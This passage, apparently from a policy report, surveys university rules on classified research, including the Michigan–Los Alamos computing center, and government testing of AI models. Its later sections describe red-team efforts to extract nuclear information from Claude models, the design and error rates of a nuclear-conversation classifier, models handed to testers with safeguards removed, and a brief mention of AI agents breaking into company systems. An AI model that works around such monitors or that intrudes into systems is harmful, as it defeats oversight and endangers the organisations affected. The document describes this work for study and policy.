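The university describes its own part as a place for unclassified research that researchers will publish, in wording close to that of the 1985 federal directive on fundamental research. It says the federal part will support national research and security, "including classified research", but does not say what percentage of the research will be classified.

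Patrick Fitch, a deputy director of Los Alamos, said at an open house that one of the center's computers would process "secret restricted data" about nuclear weapons, according to Michigan News Source. Steve Ceccio, who leads the project for the university, said its primary purpose was to continue Los Alamos's classified work, including research on nuclear weapons. Michigan Public's *University of Michigan chooses site for controversial "computing center" near Ypsilanti* reports that the laboratory will also use the center to support production of plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons, elsewhere.

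An answer on the university's project page, meant to reassure neighbors about security, is hard to reconcile with these statements. It says that facilities handling "sensitive information" are in specialized federal sites and "not university-based research environments". Yet the university lists classified research among the purposes of the larger part of the center.

According to Rohde, university officials admit that they probably won't know what Los Alamos is doing in the federal part of the center. At Willow Run, university officials with clearances could review the laboratory's contracts and products. Members of Michigan's new clearance committee could do the same only if Los Alamos accepted that they had a need to know. MIT could not get secret evidence from Lincoln Laboratory even though it employed the researchers there. Michigan will have even less claim to information about the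 federal part because it will not employ most of the people working there.

### Whether the research policy covers a tenant

The University of Michigan's current Regents' policy, last updated in September 2020, allows classified research if the university can accommodate the award without compromising its educational mission and the purpose is "clearly in the public interest". Officials must review each such award. Even for classified work, they may not accept an award that prevents the university from disclosing the award's existence, the sponsor's identity or a nonconfidential description of the research.

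As worded, the policy almost certainly does not cover Los Alamos's own work in the computing center. It applies to research grants, contracts and agreements "accepted by the University", and Nissen (2026), in *U-M approves $1.25B supercomputing research center despite community pushback*, describes Los Alamos as a tenant. When Los Alamos staff run a weapons simulation with federal money in their own part of the building, the university accepts no research award, so its officials have nothing to review. The policy also protects the right of the university's "faculty, staff, or students" to publish, but Los Alamos employees ordinarily do not belong to any of these groups.

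The harder cases involve people with joint appointments at Michigan and Los Alamos, which the two institutions have offered since 2024 in fields such as computational physics and radiation detection. If Los Alamos paid the university for a professor's secret research, the policy would apply and a vice president would have to approve the contract. The policy probably would not apply if the professor did that research as a part-time Los Alamos employee. The two institutions could therefore decide whether the university reviews a project by choosing which of them employs the researcher for it.

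Opponents could argue that the partnership agreement is itself a research agreement. That would probably not help them, because the university would only need to find that the classified work was clearly in the public interest, and Regents who believe in nuclear deterrence would have little difficulty doing so. The 1968 rules would have given opponents a better argument, because those rules covered any contract "supporting research" meant to destroy human life, which might include a contract to provide a building for weapons research. The university would have replied that the purpose of nuclear weapons is to prevent war.

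Michigan's constitution gives public universities enough autonomy that they need not follow local zoning. WEMU's *Ypsilanti Township vows to continue fight over U-M/Los Alamos computing center* (2026) reports that Doug Winters, the township's attorney, wants to challenge this exemption, arguing that 90 percent of the project is for Los Alamos. If the university treats the center as its own for zoning but as its tenant's for research policy, it avoids both outside control over the building and its own rules on the work inside.

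### The arguments for and against

Grasso argues that Michigan risks losing its place among leading research universities because it lacks computing power, and compares its present machines to a rotary-dial phone in a world of smartphones. He and Mason told Dingell that the center would help with medicine, extreme weather and the electrical grid. The university's best example is an AI tool that analyzes tissue during brain surgery, which it says has cut the share of patients with leftover cancer from 1 in 4 to 1 in 25. But its researchers developed the tool on existing computers, so it is better evidence that computing can help medicine than that Michigan needs this center. The university also expects the center to create more than 200 permanent research jobs.

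Grasso and Mason acknowledge that Los Alamos's research at the center could address its mission of providing nuclear deterrence options, but they say modeling is "fundamentally different" from making or testing a weapon. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon in a test since 1992 and relies on computer simulations to judge whether aging warheads still work. People who support keeping the existing weapons therefore have a reason to want those simulations to be good.

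Critics respond that the simulations no longer serve only to maintain old weapons. In *Resistance Grows Against Michigan Data Center That Would Fuel Nuclear Weapons Research*, a report from the news site Michigan Advance republished by Truthout, Dylan Spaulding of the Union of Concerned Scientists says the program is now introducing a new warhead design. Stewart Prager, an astrophysicist at Princeton, says the government originally promised not to use the program to develop new capabilities. Ceccio rejects the distinction, calling maintenance and design "a continuum of activities". If he is right, the university cannot assure its critics that the center will support only the upkeep of existing warheads.

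Spaulding also says that universities and weapons laboratories often collaborate, and that the level of classification is what is unusual here. Nathan Kim, a doctoral student who organizes for the graduate employees' union, objects to the center's purpose whatever the level of secrecy and says it "should not be built anywhere". Most township officials' objections concern noise, power, water and the university's failure to ask for the community's consent. These would also apply to a commercial data center that did no classified work.

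Coghlan calls the project "a real sweetheart deal" for Los Alamos. Whether that is true depends on what $220 million would buy if Michigan built a smaller unclassified center alone. Neither Grasso's letter nor the university's project page makes that comparison. Without it, the university's claim that it needs more computing power does not show that it needs a nuclear weapons laboratory as a partner.

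### Whether defense money redirects open research

Rohde's main argument is that when defense agencies provide most of the money in a field, researchers choose questions that suit those agencies without being ordered to, even when the research is basic, unclassified and publishable. At Michigan, psychologists recast their studies of stress and group problem-solving as research on surveillance crews, and philosophers reworked their theories of logic to fit Project Michigan. Pentagon officials called this "painting projects blue".

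Rohde supports the argument with the history of physics. By 1949 the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the nuclear weapons program, supplied 96 percent of federal money for campus research in the physical sciences and engineering. By the mid-1960s three quarters of new physics PhDs specialized in nuclear or solid-state physics, the fields that defense agencies funded most, while some physicists dismissed cosmology and quantum theory as not "real physics". Rohde expects the Los Alamos center to have the same effect on scientific computing at Michigan, especially as civilian agencies cut their research budgets. She quotes Fitch, who wants a "loop" in which investment in national security supports basic science and the results of open research contribute to nuclear weapons.

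The evidence from Michigan can also support a milder conclusion. If a psychologist changed only the wording of a grant application, the military paid for ordinary psychology and did not redirect the research. Rohde cites the historian Paul Edwards, who describes such applications as often "a kind of make-believe", and his description fits this reading at least as well as Rohde's. The physics figures are stronger evidence of redirection, but solid-state physics also produced the transistor and companies wanted its graduates, so it is hard to tell how much of the shift the Pentagon caused.

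Los Alamos manages about $40 million in research contracts with Michigan, while the university's research spending from all sources was $2.16 billion in 2025. The contracts are too small to reshape the university, but they could matter a great deal to a computational physics department whose researchers depend on the new machines.

An openness policy cannot prevent the effect Rohde describes, because the redirected research is open. Her remedy is different funding, and her example is Michigan's Phoenix Project, which students, alumni and Regents created in 1948 as a war memorial devoted to peaceful uses of atomic energy. Its founders refused federal money, and by 1955 they had raised $7.4 million in mostly unrestricted gifts. The project ran an unclassified reactor that trained engineers from many countries, and it supported the bubble chamber, a particle detector that won its inventor a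 Nobel Prize. It showed that a university could do ambitious nuclear research without the military, but seven years of fundraising brought in less than the BOMARC contract was worth in 1956.

### The vote of November 19 and after

The Regents approved up to $785 million in construction costs on November 19, 2026, by 7 votes to 1. Paul Brown, who voted against, said in WEMU's *U-M Board of Regents votes to proceed with Ypsi Township research computing center* that the university could find a community that would consent. He objected to the location and did not mention secrecy or weapons. The university promised $5 million over five years for community projects.

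That evening nearly 400 people attended a town hall meeting against the project. One resident told CBS Detroit that the board had rushed the vote before newly elected Regents took office (*University of Michigan Board of Regents approves controversial research computing and data center*). Township officials said they would use every legal means to stop construction, and their response to the university's offer gave Allnutt (2026) his headline, *'We don't want your community benefits'*. Besides the zoning challenge, the officials want a study of whether the site contains an Indigenous burial ground. They also hope that Governor-elect Jocelyn Benson will carry out her proposed one-year moratorium on new data centers and that it will cover this center, which the university maintains is not a data center.

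The university plans to begin construction in late 2027 and operations in 2030. WEMU gives fall 2031 as the start of operations and describes a $450 million, 150,000-square-foot initial phase.

### Whether AI safety testing would run there

No published plan for the center includes testing AI models for dangerous capabilities. Grasso and Mason wrote that the center would advance AI, among other fields, and the university mentions AI for surgery and drug discovery, as well as research to reduce the energy used to train AI. Coghlan fears that AI will be combined with nuclear weapons, including their control systems, but he offers no evidence that the center would do such work. The university says the center will have no role in real-time military operations.

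Los Alamos could still decide to test AI models for nuclear knowledge at the Ypsilanti center. Government laboratories already run such tests, and a computer approved for Restricted Data is the kind of machine they need. Los Alamos's own cleared staff would presumably do the testing, under federal rules and outside the university's research policy, and the university might not know about it. Michigan's own professors could propose a classified AI safety project under the Regents' policy without waiting for the center, but they would have to persuade a vice president that it was clearly in the public interest.

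## Universities that allow classified research under conditions

American universities have different rules on classified research. Stanford refuses it, MIT keeps it at Lincoln Laboratory, and Michigan accepts it if officials find that it serves the public interest. In *Classified Research and the Open University*, Roberts, who was vice provost for research at Kansas, compared the published policies of similar universities. Some outright bans had what he called an "escape valve". Chicago and Berkeley, for example, barred classified research on campus but accepted it in national laboratories. Others opposed such research but had a procedure for exceptions, which they usually justified by the national or public interest.

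A university's stated position is therefore a poor guide to what it will accept. More depends on who can approve an exception, where the work may take place, whether students may join it and whether it counts toward tenure. Two large public universities rewrote their procedures in the 2010s, Wisconsin after a state law and Maryland after administrators sought closer work with intelligence agencies.

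### The Wisconsin law of 2014

No Wisconsin statute dealt with classified research at the state's universities until 2014, according to *2013 Wisconsin Act 289*, the Wisconsin Legislative Council's memorandum on the new law. The main campus at Madison had its own policy, adopted in 2005, which shares its title and much of its wording with MIT's campus rule. The university refused restrictions on publication or participation, but the vice chancellor for research could make "very rare" exceptions for research that was critically important to the university's mission and served a demonstrable greater good. Associated Press (2014) overlooked this exception when it reported that existing policies barred classified projects on campus.

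In February 2014, Wisconsin state senator Paul Farrow introduced *Senate Bill 578*, which would have permitted classified research and created an exemption from the state's open records law. The Badger Herald, a student newspaper, reported that a committee removed a clause exempting all research in the University of Wisconsin System, secret or not. The Senate bill lapsed on April 8, but Governor Scott Walker signed its Assembly companion into law on April 16. A faculty report later cited the Senate bill by mistake.

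The proposal had support from within the university and met little resistance. A Senate committee endorsed it 5 to 0. The Wisconsin Technology Council, which promotes technology businesses and backed the bill, gave the final votes as 33–0 in the Senate and 99–0 in the Assembly, although The Badger Herald reported a voice vote in the Assembly. Martin Cadwallader, Madison's graduate dean and vice chancellor for research, appeared in favor at the public hearing, according to the Wisconsin Senate's *Record of Committee Proceedings* (2014). The State of Wisconsin's lobbying register entry for the bill, *Senate Bill 578*, also lists PROFS, which lobbies for the Madison faculty, among the supporters.

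The main argument for the law was financial. The governor's office expected it to increase federal research funding, according to The Daily Cardinal's *Gov. Walker signs bill allowing classified research in UW System* (2014). The Technology Council argued that Wisconsin was missing out on grants and contracts.

The Wisconsin Legislature's *2013 Assembly Bill 729* (2014) lets the system's Board of Regents accept contracts with security classifications, or similar limits on publication or participation, on five conditions. The research must further national security interests and adequately protect the educational interests of participating students. Suitable facilities must be available on or off campus, and the sponsor must pay all extra security costs. The campus chancellor, in consultation with the faculty, must also approve a process for accepting such contracts. Each year the regents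 must report to the legislature's finance committee how many contracts they considered and what happened to them.

### What the Madison faculty group recommended

Three weeks before Walker signed the bill, the chair of a faculty governing committee at the University of Wisconsin–Madison appointed a group to review the university's policy. Gregory Moses, a professor of engineering physics, led the group, and its members included the interim director of the university's research park. In its *University Committee Faculty Working Group on Classified Research Final Report* (2014), the group supported classified work by professors but wanted them to do it off campus.

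Its reasons were largely practical. A room for the most sensitive classified work, known as a SCIF, needs several layers of locks, shielding against electronic eavesdropping, encrypted communications and armed guards who can arrive within five minutes. Staff who submit proposals, administer contracts and run payroll typically need clearances as well. The group estimated that a clearance costs $40,000 or more and takes 6 to 18 months. In 2002, MIT's faculty committee had also worried about needing a second administration for classified work.

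Much of the science behind a secret project is open, so professors can contribute to one without bringing secrecy to campus. The group gave the example of a computer model that predicts how pollution spreads. The model is unclassified, but the result of applying it to radioactive material from a "dirty bomb" is classified. A professor could develop and publish the model on campus and run the sensitive calculation elsewhere, such as in the SCIF that a nonprofit consortium had already built in the nearby research park. The group proposed that an outside organization of this kind handle the contracts.

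Much of University of Wisconsin–Madison's *University Committee Faculty Working Group on Classified Research Final Report Appendices* (2014) is material the group collected from nine other universities. Their policies vary more than the group suggested when it called them "quite comparable" to Madison's. Berkeley refused all classified projects, even those classified only to give researchers access to secret information. The University of Texas at Austin accepted classified contracts if it expected them to yield significant new publications soon. Virginia judged each project on its merits but kept work that needed closed rooms out of mainly academic buildings. Johns Hopkins allowed no classified research on its academic campuses, but its Applied Physics Laboratory did $480 million of it a year. For Georgia Tech, the group included a description of its defense work but no policy. Most of these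 universities were reluctant to mix secret work with teaching, which may be all the group meant by "comparable".

The group was less convincing on careers. It recommended that classified work should not "negatively influence" decisions on tenure or promotion, or the completion of a doctorate. But it also asked how a department would evaluate a "star" researcher whose large program was secret, and did not answer. It warned that professors could abuse their power over students on a classified project, where department chairs and deans could not review what was happening.

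### The Madison policy since 2015

The University of Wisconsin–Madison's current policy dates from January 2015. The university still generally refuses research that limits publication or excludes members of the university, but the vice chancellor for research may accept a classified contract that meets four conditions, taken almost word for word from state law. This exception is broader than before, because the earlier policy also required that exceptions be very rare and that the research be critically important to the university's mission. Almost any defense contract meets the condition of furthering national security interests, so the new test is mainly about facilities, costs and the treatment of students.

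Facilities are the hardest condition to satisfy. According to the policy, the campus has neither secure rooms that meet federal standards nor cleared staff to administer classified research. Classified work must therefore be done off campus, at a site such as the SCIF in the research park, whose operator handles the contract and supports the university's share through a subcontract.

Officials did not adopt the group's recommendation on tenure. They warn instead that classified work may make promotion harder to assess, and advise untenured professors to ask their mentors how the department will judge it. Students need an exception from the provost to write a thesis that requires secrecy. If the provost grants one, the student's advisers must confirm that the student understands the likely damage to their publication record, and decide in advance how to judge a thesis that the rest of the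 university cannot read.

The reports to the legislature would show whether the law brought in the contracts its supporters expected. As of January 2025, FindLaw's copy of the statutes still included the requirement to file them.

### Maryland's waivers

Since 1991 the University System of Maryland has had a policy against research that its members cannot publish openly, with exceptions by waiver. Classified work had to take place off campus and serve the interests of both the university system and the nation. Keith Marzullo, dean of the information studies college at College Park, told The Diamondback, the campus newspaper, that the policy did not explain how to get a waiver, who decided on requests or what criteria they used.

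Provost Mary Ann Rankin asked for a review in August 2016, according to the University of Maryland Senate's *Senate Bill 16-17-06* (2016). The university was planning a cybersecurity institute that would work with the National Security Agency (NSA) and private companies. Michael Wertheimer, a former NSA research director who joined the university in 2014, came up with the idea for the institute and was among those pushing for a clearer policy.

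Wertheimer thought sending secret work off campus had failed, and he said of the new institute, "I want us in." He told The Diamondback that an off-campus language research center, funded mainly by the NSA, could never get the linguistics department to work with it "in any meaningful way". At another center, about 80 percent of the work was unclassified and a whole floor was for students, but few of them went there.

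Wertheimer's account is evidence against the off-campus sites that faculty groups at MIT and Wisconsin recommended. An off-campus site protects students from secrecy, but it can also separate them from the open research done there. Michigan had a similar problem at Willow Run. However, he was promoting an institute, and linguists may have had their own reasons for avoiding the NSA.

Joann Boughman, a senior official of the university system, worried that companies might bar professors from publishing, when a university has a "basic need" to share information with the world. The subcommittee that drafted the proposal, which Marzullo led, conceded that publication delays could disadvantage students and untenured professors. It thought the university could do restricted research on campus by securing the space.

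On February 9, 2017, the Senate voted 98 to 14, with 3 abstentions, to continue allowing restricted research case by case and to add a procedure for waivers. Senators amended the criteria so that a project's educational opportunities would count as well as its career opportunities. The changes needed President Wallace Loh's approval, and the Senate marked the bill completed on February 20.

The vote made exceptions easier to request and easier for other professors to monitor. Under the new procedure, researchers assess a proposed project against a checklist of terms and conditions from the Division of Research. They must complete training before leading a restricted project. The university compiles an internal report on restricted research every quarter, and the Research Council, a Senate body, presents the contents of the four reports each year. The council must also review the guidelines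 after one year and every three years after that. Unpublished work does not count toward tenure or promotion.

Reka Montfort, the Senate's director, said the university had approved restricted research only "two or three times" and expected it to remain extremely uncommon. The small number of approvals is weak evidence of low demand, because researchers had no procedure for requesting a waiver.

Marzullo said that other universities in the Big Ten, a group of 14 mostly public universities that includes Maryland, approved restricted proposals "in the single digits", with a maximum of 12 in one year. A University of Maryland Senate survey suggests a wider range. Illinois officials reported about two dozen active national security projects and about ten requests a month for company secrecy, which they routinely approved. Marzullo's maximum can therefore be right for Illinois only if he left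 out company secrecy requests. At Indiana, no researcher had ever asked the review committee for an exception. Both universities allowed restricted research on paper, so something else must explain the difference. Illinois had recently built a dedicated facility for classified work, which may be part of the explanation.

The survey includes interviews with two Michigan graduate students who worked on a ceramic material for General Electric's jet engines. Both were pleased with the experience, and one said it had given them better industry contacts than their colleagues had. But one reported that earlier students had joined without knowing about the limits on publishing, and the other said that students who studied how the material fails had a much harder time publishing. Two students are a tiny sample, but safety research is largely about how things fail, so the second point suggests that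 a sponsor's restrictions would hurt it most by limiting what researchers can publish about failures.

### Four other ways of containing secret work

Carnegie Mellon, New Mexico, Arizona State and George Washington try to keep classified research away from ordinary teaching, but in different ways.

| University | Who approves | Where | Students | Tenure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Wisconsin–Madison | Vice chancellor for research | Off campus, for lack of secure rooms | Yes, but a secret thesis needs the provost's exception | Hard to assess; no fixed rule |
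| University of Maryland | The university, by waiver | Classified work off campus | Yes, with advice on the risks | Unpublished work does not count |
| Carnegie Mellon University | Sponsored research office; provost in doubtful cases | Semi-autonomous units only | Occasionally, without academic credit | Counts only after release |
| University of New Mexico | Security officer reviews contracts; no review of merit | Government agency facilities only | Yes, but no classified data in theses | No rule in the policy |
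| Arizona State University | Faculty committee, then a group including a regent and the president | On campus only if it meets five criteria | Not for degree work | Does not count |
| George Washington University | President, as an exception | Elsewhere, as private work | As individuals, without credit | Only public work counts |

Carnegie Mellon University's *Policy on Restricted Research* (1988) confines secret work to "semi-autonomous units" that belong to no academic department. It names the Mellon Institute and the Software Engineering Institute, which the Defense Department funds. The president designates these units after consulting the faculty. Professors may do restricted research there only as consultants or on formal leave from their departments. The policy also covers company secrets, since any project that requires a publication delay of more than six months counts as restricted.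 Each year the University Research Council reviews a list of restricted projects and reports on them to the faculty and student senates.

The University of New Mexico's *E10*, which took effect in May 2026, allows classified research only at a government contracting agency's facility, not on university property. Within that limit, professors choose their own projects as a matter of academic freedom, and no committee judges the merits. Frederick Terman made the same argument at Stanford, but New Mexico applies it only off campus. The university holds facility clearances from both the Defense and Energy Departments, so its staff can get clearances through it. The rule is less of a burden on researchers there than it would be in most places, because Sandia National Laboratories, which does nuclear weapons work, is in the same city. The faculty first approved a policy in 1973. Most of the 2026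 text concerns federal security procedures, so compliance seems to have been a main purpose of the revision.

Arizona State University's *RSP 404* (1986, revised March 2026) sets five criteria for classified research that restricts access to a campus facility. The project must need facilities or people unique to the university, and it must be a critical public service during a local, state or national emergency. Students may not use it for their degrees, and it cannot count toward tenure, promotion or merit pay. Other researchers must keep adequate access to campus facilities, and the sponsor must pay for any special equipment or space. A long-running program would have trouble meeting the emergency condition. But the policy defines "on-campus" as the areas dedicated to education and research with students, so a separate building without students might be exempt from some of these limits.

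At Arizona State University, five professors review proposals for classified research without seeing the classified details. A management group that includes a regent, the president and the security officer must then certify that the project meets the criteria. If the university rejects the professors' recommendation, it must explain why in writing. The policy cites faculty reports and University Senate motions among its sources, so professors helped shape it.

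George Washington University's *Classified Research Policy* bars classified research and data from its campuses unless the president makes an exception. The university does not obtain clearances for its staff, but it encourages professors who want to do classified work to get a clearance elsewhere and work as consultants, which is practical in Washington. It also suggests they look for ways to coordinate that work with unclassified projects on campus while avoiding any appearance that the university is involved. Terman's complaint about Harvard would apply here too. In its defense, George Washington evaluates professors only on what they make public, so it cannot rely on their secret work to raise their standing.

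Arizona State and George Washington also leave researchers some discretion over dangerous unclassified findings. Arizona State does not prohibit restrictions that researchers impose on themselves as a matter of professional ethics. George Washington advises researchers to consider delaying publication if enemies of the United States could exploit their methods or results.

### Whether to regulate classification at all

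Roberts wanted universities to drop their policies on classified research. He had spent 20 years on national security projects and argued that classification and limits on publication are different things, because some classified projects yield publishable papers and some unclassified ones do not. Universities already keep patients' names and companies' data confidential while publishing the findings. He thought they should refuse contracts with unlimited publication restrictions, but allow rare exceptions through a faculty committee and the provost. He would still have banned classified theses, secret contracts and guarded top-secret buildings on campus.

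One of Roberts's examples was a new professor's proposal at Kansas titled "The KILL Missile System". At the time, Kansas barred research intended to destroy or incapacitate people, and staff were ready to reject the proposal under that rule. The project turned out to be fundamental research on aerodynamics. Roberts blamed the subject-matter rule, although the title must also have contributed.

Roberts's comparison with medical records is useful but incomplete. A hospital study can omit patients' names and still report all its findings. In a classified project, the government may decide that the findings themselves are secret, and may later change what it considers secret. Still, his approach would help researchers who need to see classified data but can publish all their conclusions. Michigan restored its clearance in 2019 for two projects of that kind, which Berkeley's rule would have barred.

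### Minnesota and the direction of change

Some universities have hardly changed their policies. Carnegie Mellon still posts its 1988 policy, and George Washington last materially changed its own in 2021. But Minnesota made exceptions easier in July 2025. In the Maryland survey of 2016, a Minnesota official had described its exception process as "not for the faint of heart". The university had used the process once since January 2013, and it took about six weeks.

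The University of Minnesota approved no more than one restricted project a year from 2010 to 2019 and has averaged about five a year since 2020, according to figures that the student newspaper, the Minnesota Daily, obtained. Five a year is a small number for a large research university, although the newspaper wrote that secret research had "skyrocketed". Many of the projects were probably not classified, because the count includes projects that limit who may take part and may include projects involving company secrets. The count covers every field, so it does not measure sensitive AI work.

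Minnesota used to have a Senate subcommittee review every request, and the vice president for research made the final decision. It now sorts requests into three levels of risk. An associate vice president can approve "low risk" projects, including those that exclude people from certain countries of concern. The vice president can approve "medium risk" projects, which may exclude anyone who is not a US citizen or permanent resident. Only "high risk" projects, such as those that prohibit publication outright, go through the full committee review.

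These levels reflect a judgment about which restrictions matter. A project that excludes a Chinese doctoral student can count as low risk, though MIT and Wisconsin both tell researchers that foreign students should not be singled out for restriction. An internal presentation acknowledged that more restricted research may put foreign students at a disadvantage.

Federal money was a major reason for the change. From 2023, Minnesota officials planned a national security research institute to build partnerships with the Defense Department and similar organizations, but they canceled its launch in 2025. A 2023 task force for the institute wrote that the uncertain exception process made professors less willing to apply for restricted projects, and that reviewers might lack the expertise to judge them. Officials attributed the growth to researchers' interests and needs and to increasing federal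 restrictions on publication and foreign participation.

Professors were divided. Perry Leo, who heads aerospace engineering, valued defense funding for basic research but wanted his doctoral students to publish openly and defend their theses in public. Richard McGehee, a mathematician, said that secret research "doesn't belong on the University campus". He resigned as department chair in 1990 over a proposed Army collaboration. He said the university needed his signature for the collaboration and, when he refused, changed its policy to remove that requirement.

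The growth began five years before Minnesota loosened its rule, so the new policy cannot have caused it. The old process did not prevent a fivefold rise when federal sponsors imposed more restrictions and researchers wanted the work. The old process may still have discouraged some projects, as the task force believed, but the figures cover only a few months under the new rule, which is too short a time to show how many.

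## Testing AI models with classified information

Some tests of AI models use classified information from the start. Testing a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons requires examiners who know real weapon designs, and government specialists who test a model's hacking ability may use methods they want to keep secret. Stanford would refuse to hold such tests on campus, and Harvard or MIT would have to make a rare exception. Wisconsin's rules would permit the work, but its Madison campus has no secure rooms for it. Federal agencies run the tests and work directly with the companies that build the models.

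### Nuclear weapons knowledge

In April 2024 the US nuclear weapons agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), began testing Anthropic's Claude models. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA staff first tried to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet. A pilot program that ran until February 2025 let them do the same with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They worked in a top secret environment, and Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a leading AI model in one.

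In October 2024, the White House issued a national security memorandum assigning NNSA to lead the government's testing of advanced models for nuclear and radiological risk, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024).

Testers have to use a copy of the model that runs on computers approved for secret work, where the questions and answers can stay. A commercial chatbot sends every question to computers that the company controls, so an NNSA physicist who typed in a question based on a real weapon design would be disclosing classified information to people without clearances.

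The questions are secret because good ones test the steps on which success depends, so a list of them would reveal which steps matter and where an amateur is likely to go wrong. The marking scheme is even more sensitive because it contains the answers. Even a grade can reveal sensitive information, because the open literature has many conflicting claims about nuclear weapons and an outsider cannot easily tell which are right. When an expert marks a model's answer correct, that confirms one of those claims, even if the model assembled the answer entirely from public sources.

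NNSA could publish much else about such a test without revealing how weapons work, including the number of questions, how often the graders disagreed, and whether people using the model did better than people using a search engine. An overall score would reveal almost nothing about weapon design, though it might help a would-be bomb maker choose a model. In its account of the partnership, Anthropic does not report how well Claude did.

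### The classifier

Anthropic has published more about a tool that came out of the tests. After a year of testing, NNSA gave the company a list of indicators that separate conversations about building nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency prepared the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's team to use it, and the team turned it into a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories.

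NNSA had to keep some information classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so neither could show the other the material most needed to check the classifier. Anthropic instead used example prompts from NNSA to generate artificial ones, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran these through the classifier and sent the scores to NNSA, which checked whether the classifier had labeled each prompt correctly. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

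The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the prompts about weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones, so 96.2 percent of its labels were right. These figures imply that nearly three quarters of the prompts were about weapons, so if there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags one in every hundred harmless conversations could easily make no mistakes on 80, and harmless conversations must far outnumber dangerous ones in ordinary use. After Anthropic began running the classifier on a share of real conversations, it flagged some that were only about news from the Middle East. Anthropic cleared these with a second tool that reviews several flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught the company's own testers, who did not know it was running.

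Outsiders can check this arithmetic, but they must trust NNSA and Anthropic to have chosen the right indicators. NNSA has little reason to exaggerate, but Anthropic has some. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes the partnership as a search for ways to use Claude safely in top secret environments, so the company was also preparing a product for government customers. Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other companies could build similar tools with NNSA.

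Anthropic names NNSA and the Energy Department's national laboratories as its partners, but no universities. The Energy Department's AI plans mention academic partners, but for building scientific and security systems. Some universities are indirectly connected. The University of California, for example, is a member of the companies that manage Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the two laboratories that design nuclear weapons, though its Berkeley campus refuses classified projects.

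If Harvard dropped its ban, its physicists would still need clearances, a computer approved for nuclear secrets, and NNSA's agreement that they had a need to know. NNSA's staff already have all three. Professors could more easily work on the unclassified parts of the problem, such as estimating how often a classifier errs when dangerous conversations are rare.

### CAISI's agreements with companies

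The government also tests AI models for dangers other than nuclear weapons, through CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI center, which negotiates access to the models. CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and in August 2024 it announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, as MeriTalk reported. These gave the government access to major new models before and after their release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

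When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025, its tasks included leading "unclassified evaluations" of AI capabilities that might threaten national security, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier ones. The agreements "support testing in classified environments", according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by NIST, CAISI's parent institute. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, but NIST did not say how many used classified information.

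Officials from other agencies may take part in the evaluations. They also give CAISI feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from across the government who work on AI and national security. So a cyber specialist from one agency and a weapons expert from another can examine the same model, each using classified information that CAISI's own staff may not have. The announcement mentions no role for universities.

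Companies frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. A tester who wants to know whether a model can write an attack program learns little if the model refuses. Anthropic says it gave CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected. It also gave the testers details of how its safeguards work, a record of known vulnerabilities, and direct access to its classifiers' scores.

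Anyone who stole this material could use it to misuse the model, so a company has reason to limit access even when nothing in the test is classified. A university group could ask for the same access under a confidentiality agreement, but it would have to satisfy both the company and its own university's openness policy.

### Executive Order 14409 and the August framework

*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, put security agencies in charge of testing models for hacking ability. It does not cover nuclear or biological tests. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" to measure how capable models are at cyber operations. Agencies also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after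 consulting other officials.

A developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the two sides choose together. Early access is partly meant to let operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defenses. The order states that none of this authorizes a mandatory license or permit for releasing a model.

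The Congressional Research Service noted that the order does not define "covered frontier model." It warned that a voluntary scheme could miss dangerous models if a major developer does not take part or if 30 days is too short. It also noted that collecting sensitive details about many models in federal computer systems would create a target for attackers.

Companies may feel less free to refuse a voluntary review than the order implies. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, reports that the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but the tests apparently had little influence on the decision. A developer who saw this has good reason to cooperate.

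Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the administration said it had finished the framework by its August 1 deadline, but would not disclose its contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using it. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the framework came only weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems. Leading developers were due at the White House on August 4 to discuss the framework.

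The order is therefore the main public source on what companies are asked to do under the framework. Herald Business' *White House finalizes AI security testing framework* reported that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, and that an official would not say how agencies would report the results. The article describes early access as a requirement, but the order and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* both call it voluntary.

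The White House had still not released the framework on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, had sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration that month. But the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

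Universities could have some role under the order. It directs agencies to share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", but does not define "researchers". A professor without a clearance could not receive a classified assessment. A cleared Stanford professor could read one at a government site, because Stanford allows secret work off campus, but could not use it in an open paper. The order also directs the White House budget office to look for grant money for AI that detects software vulnerabilities. Universities could compete for that money, and some of the research might be entirely open.

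### The halt to public reports

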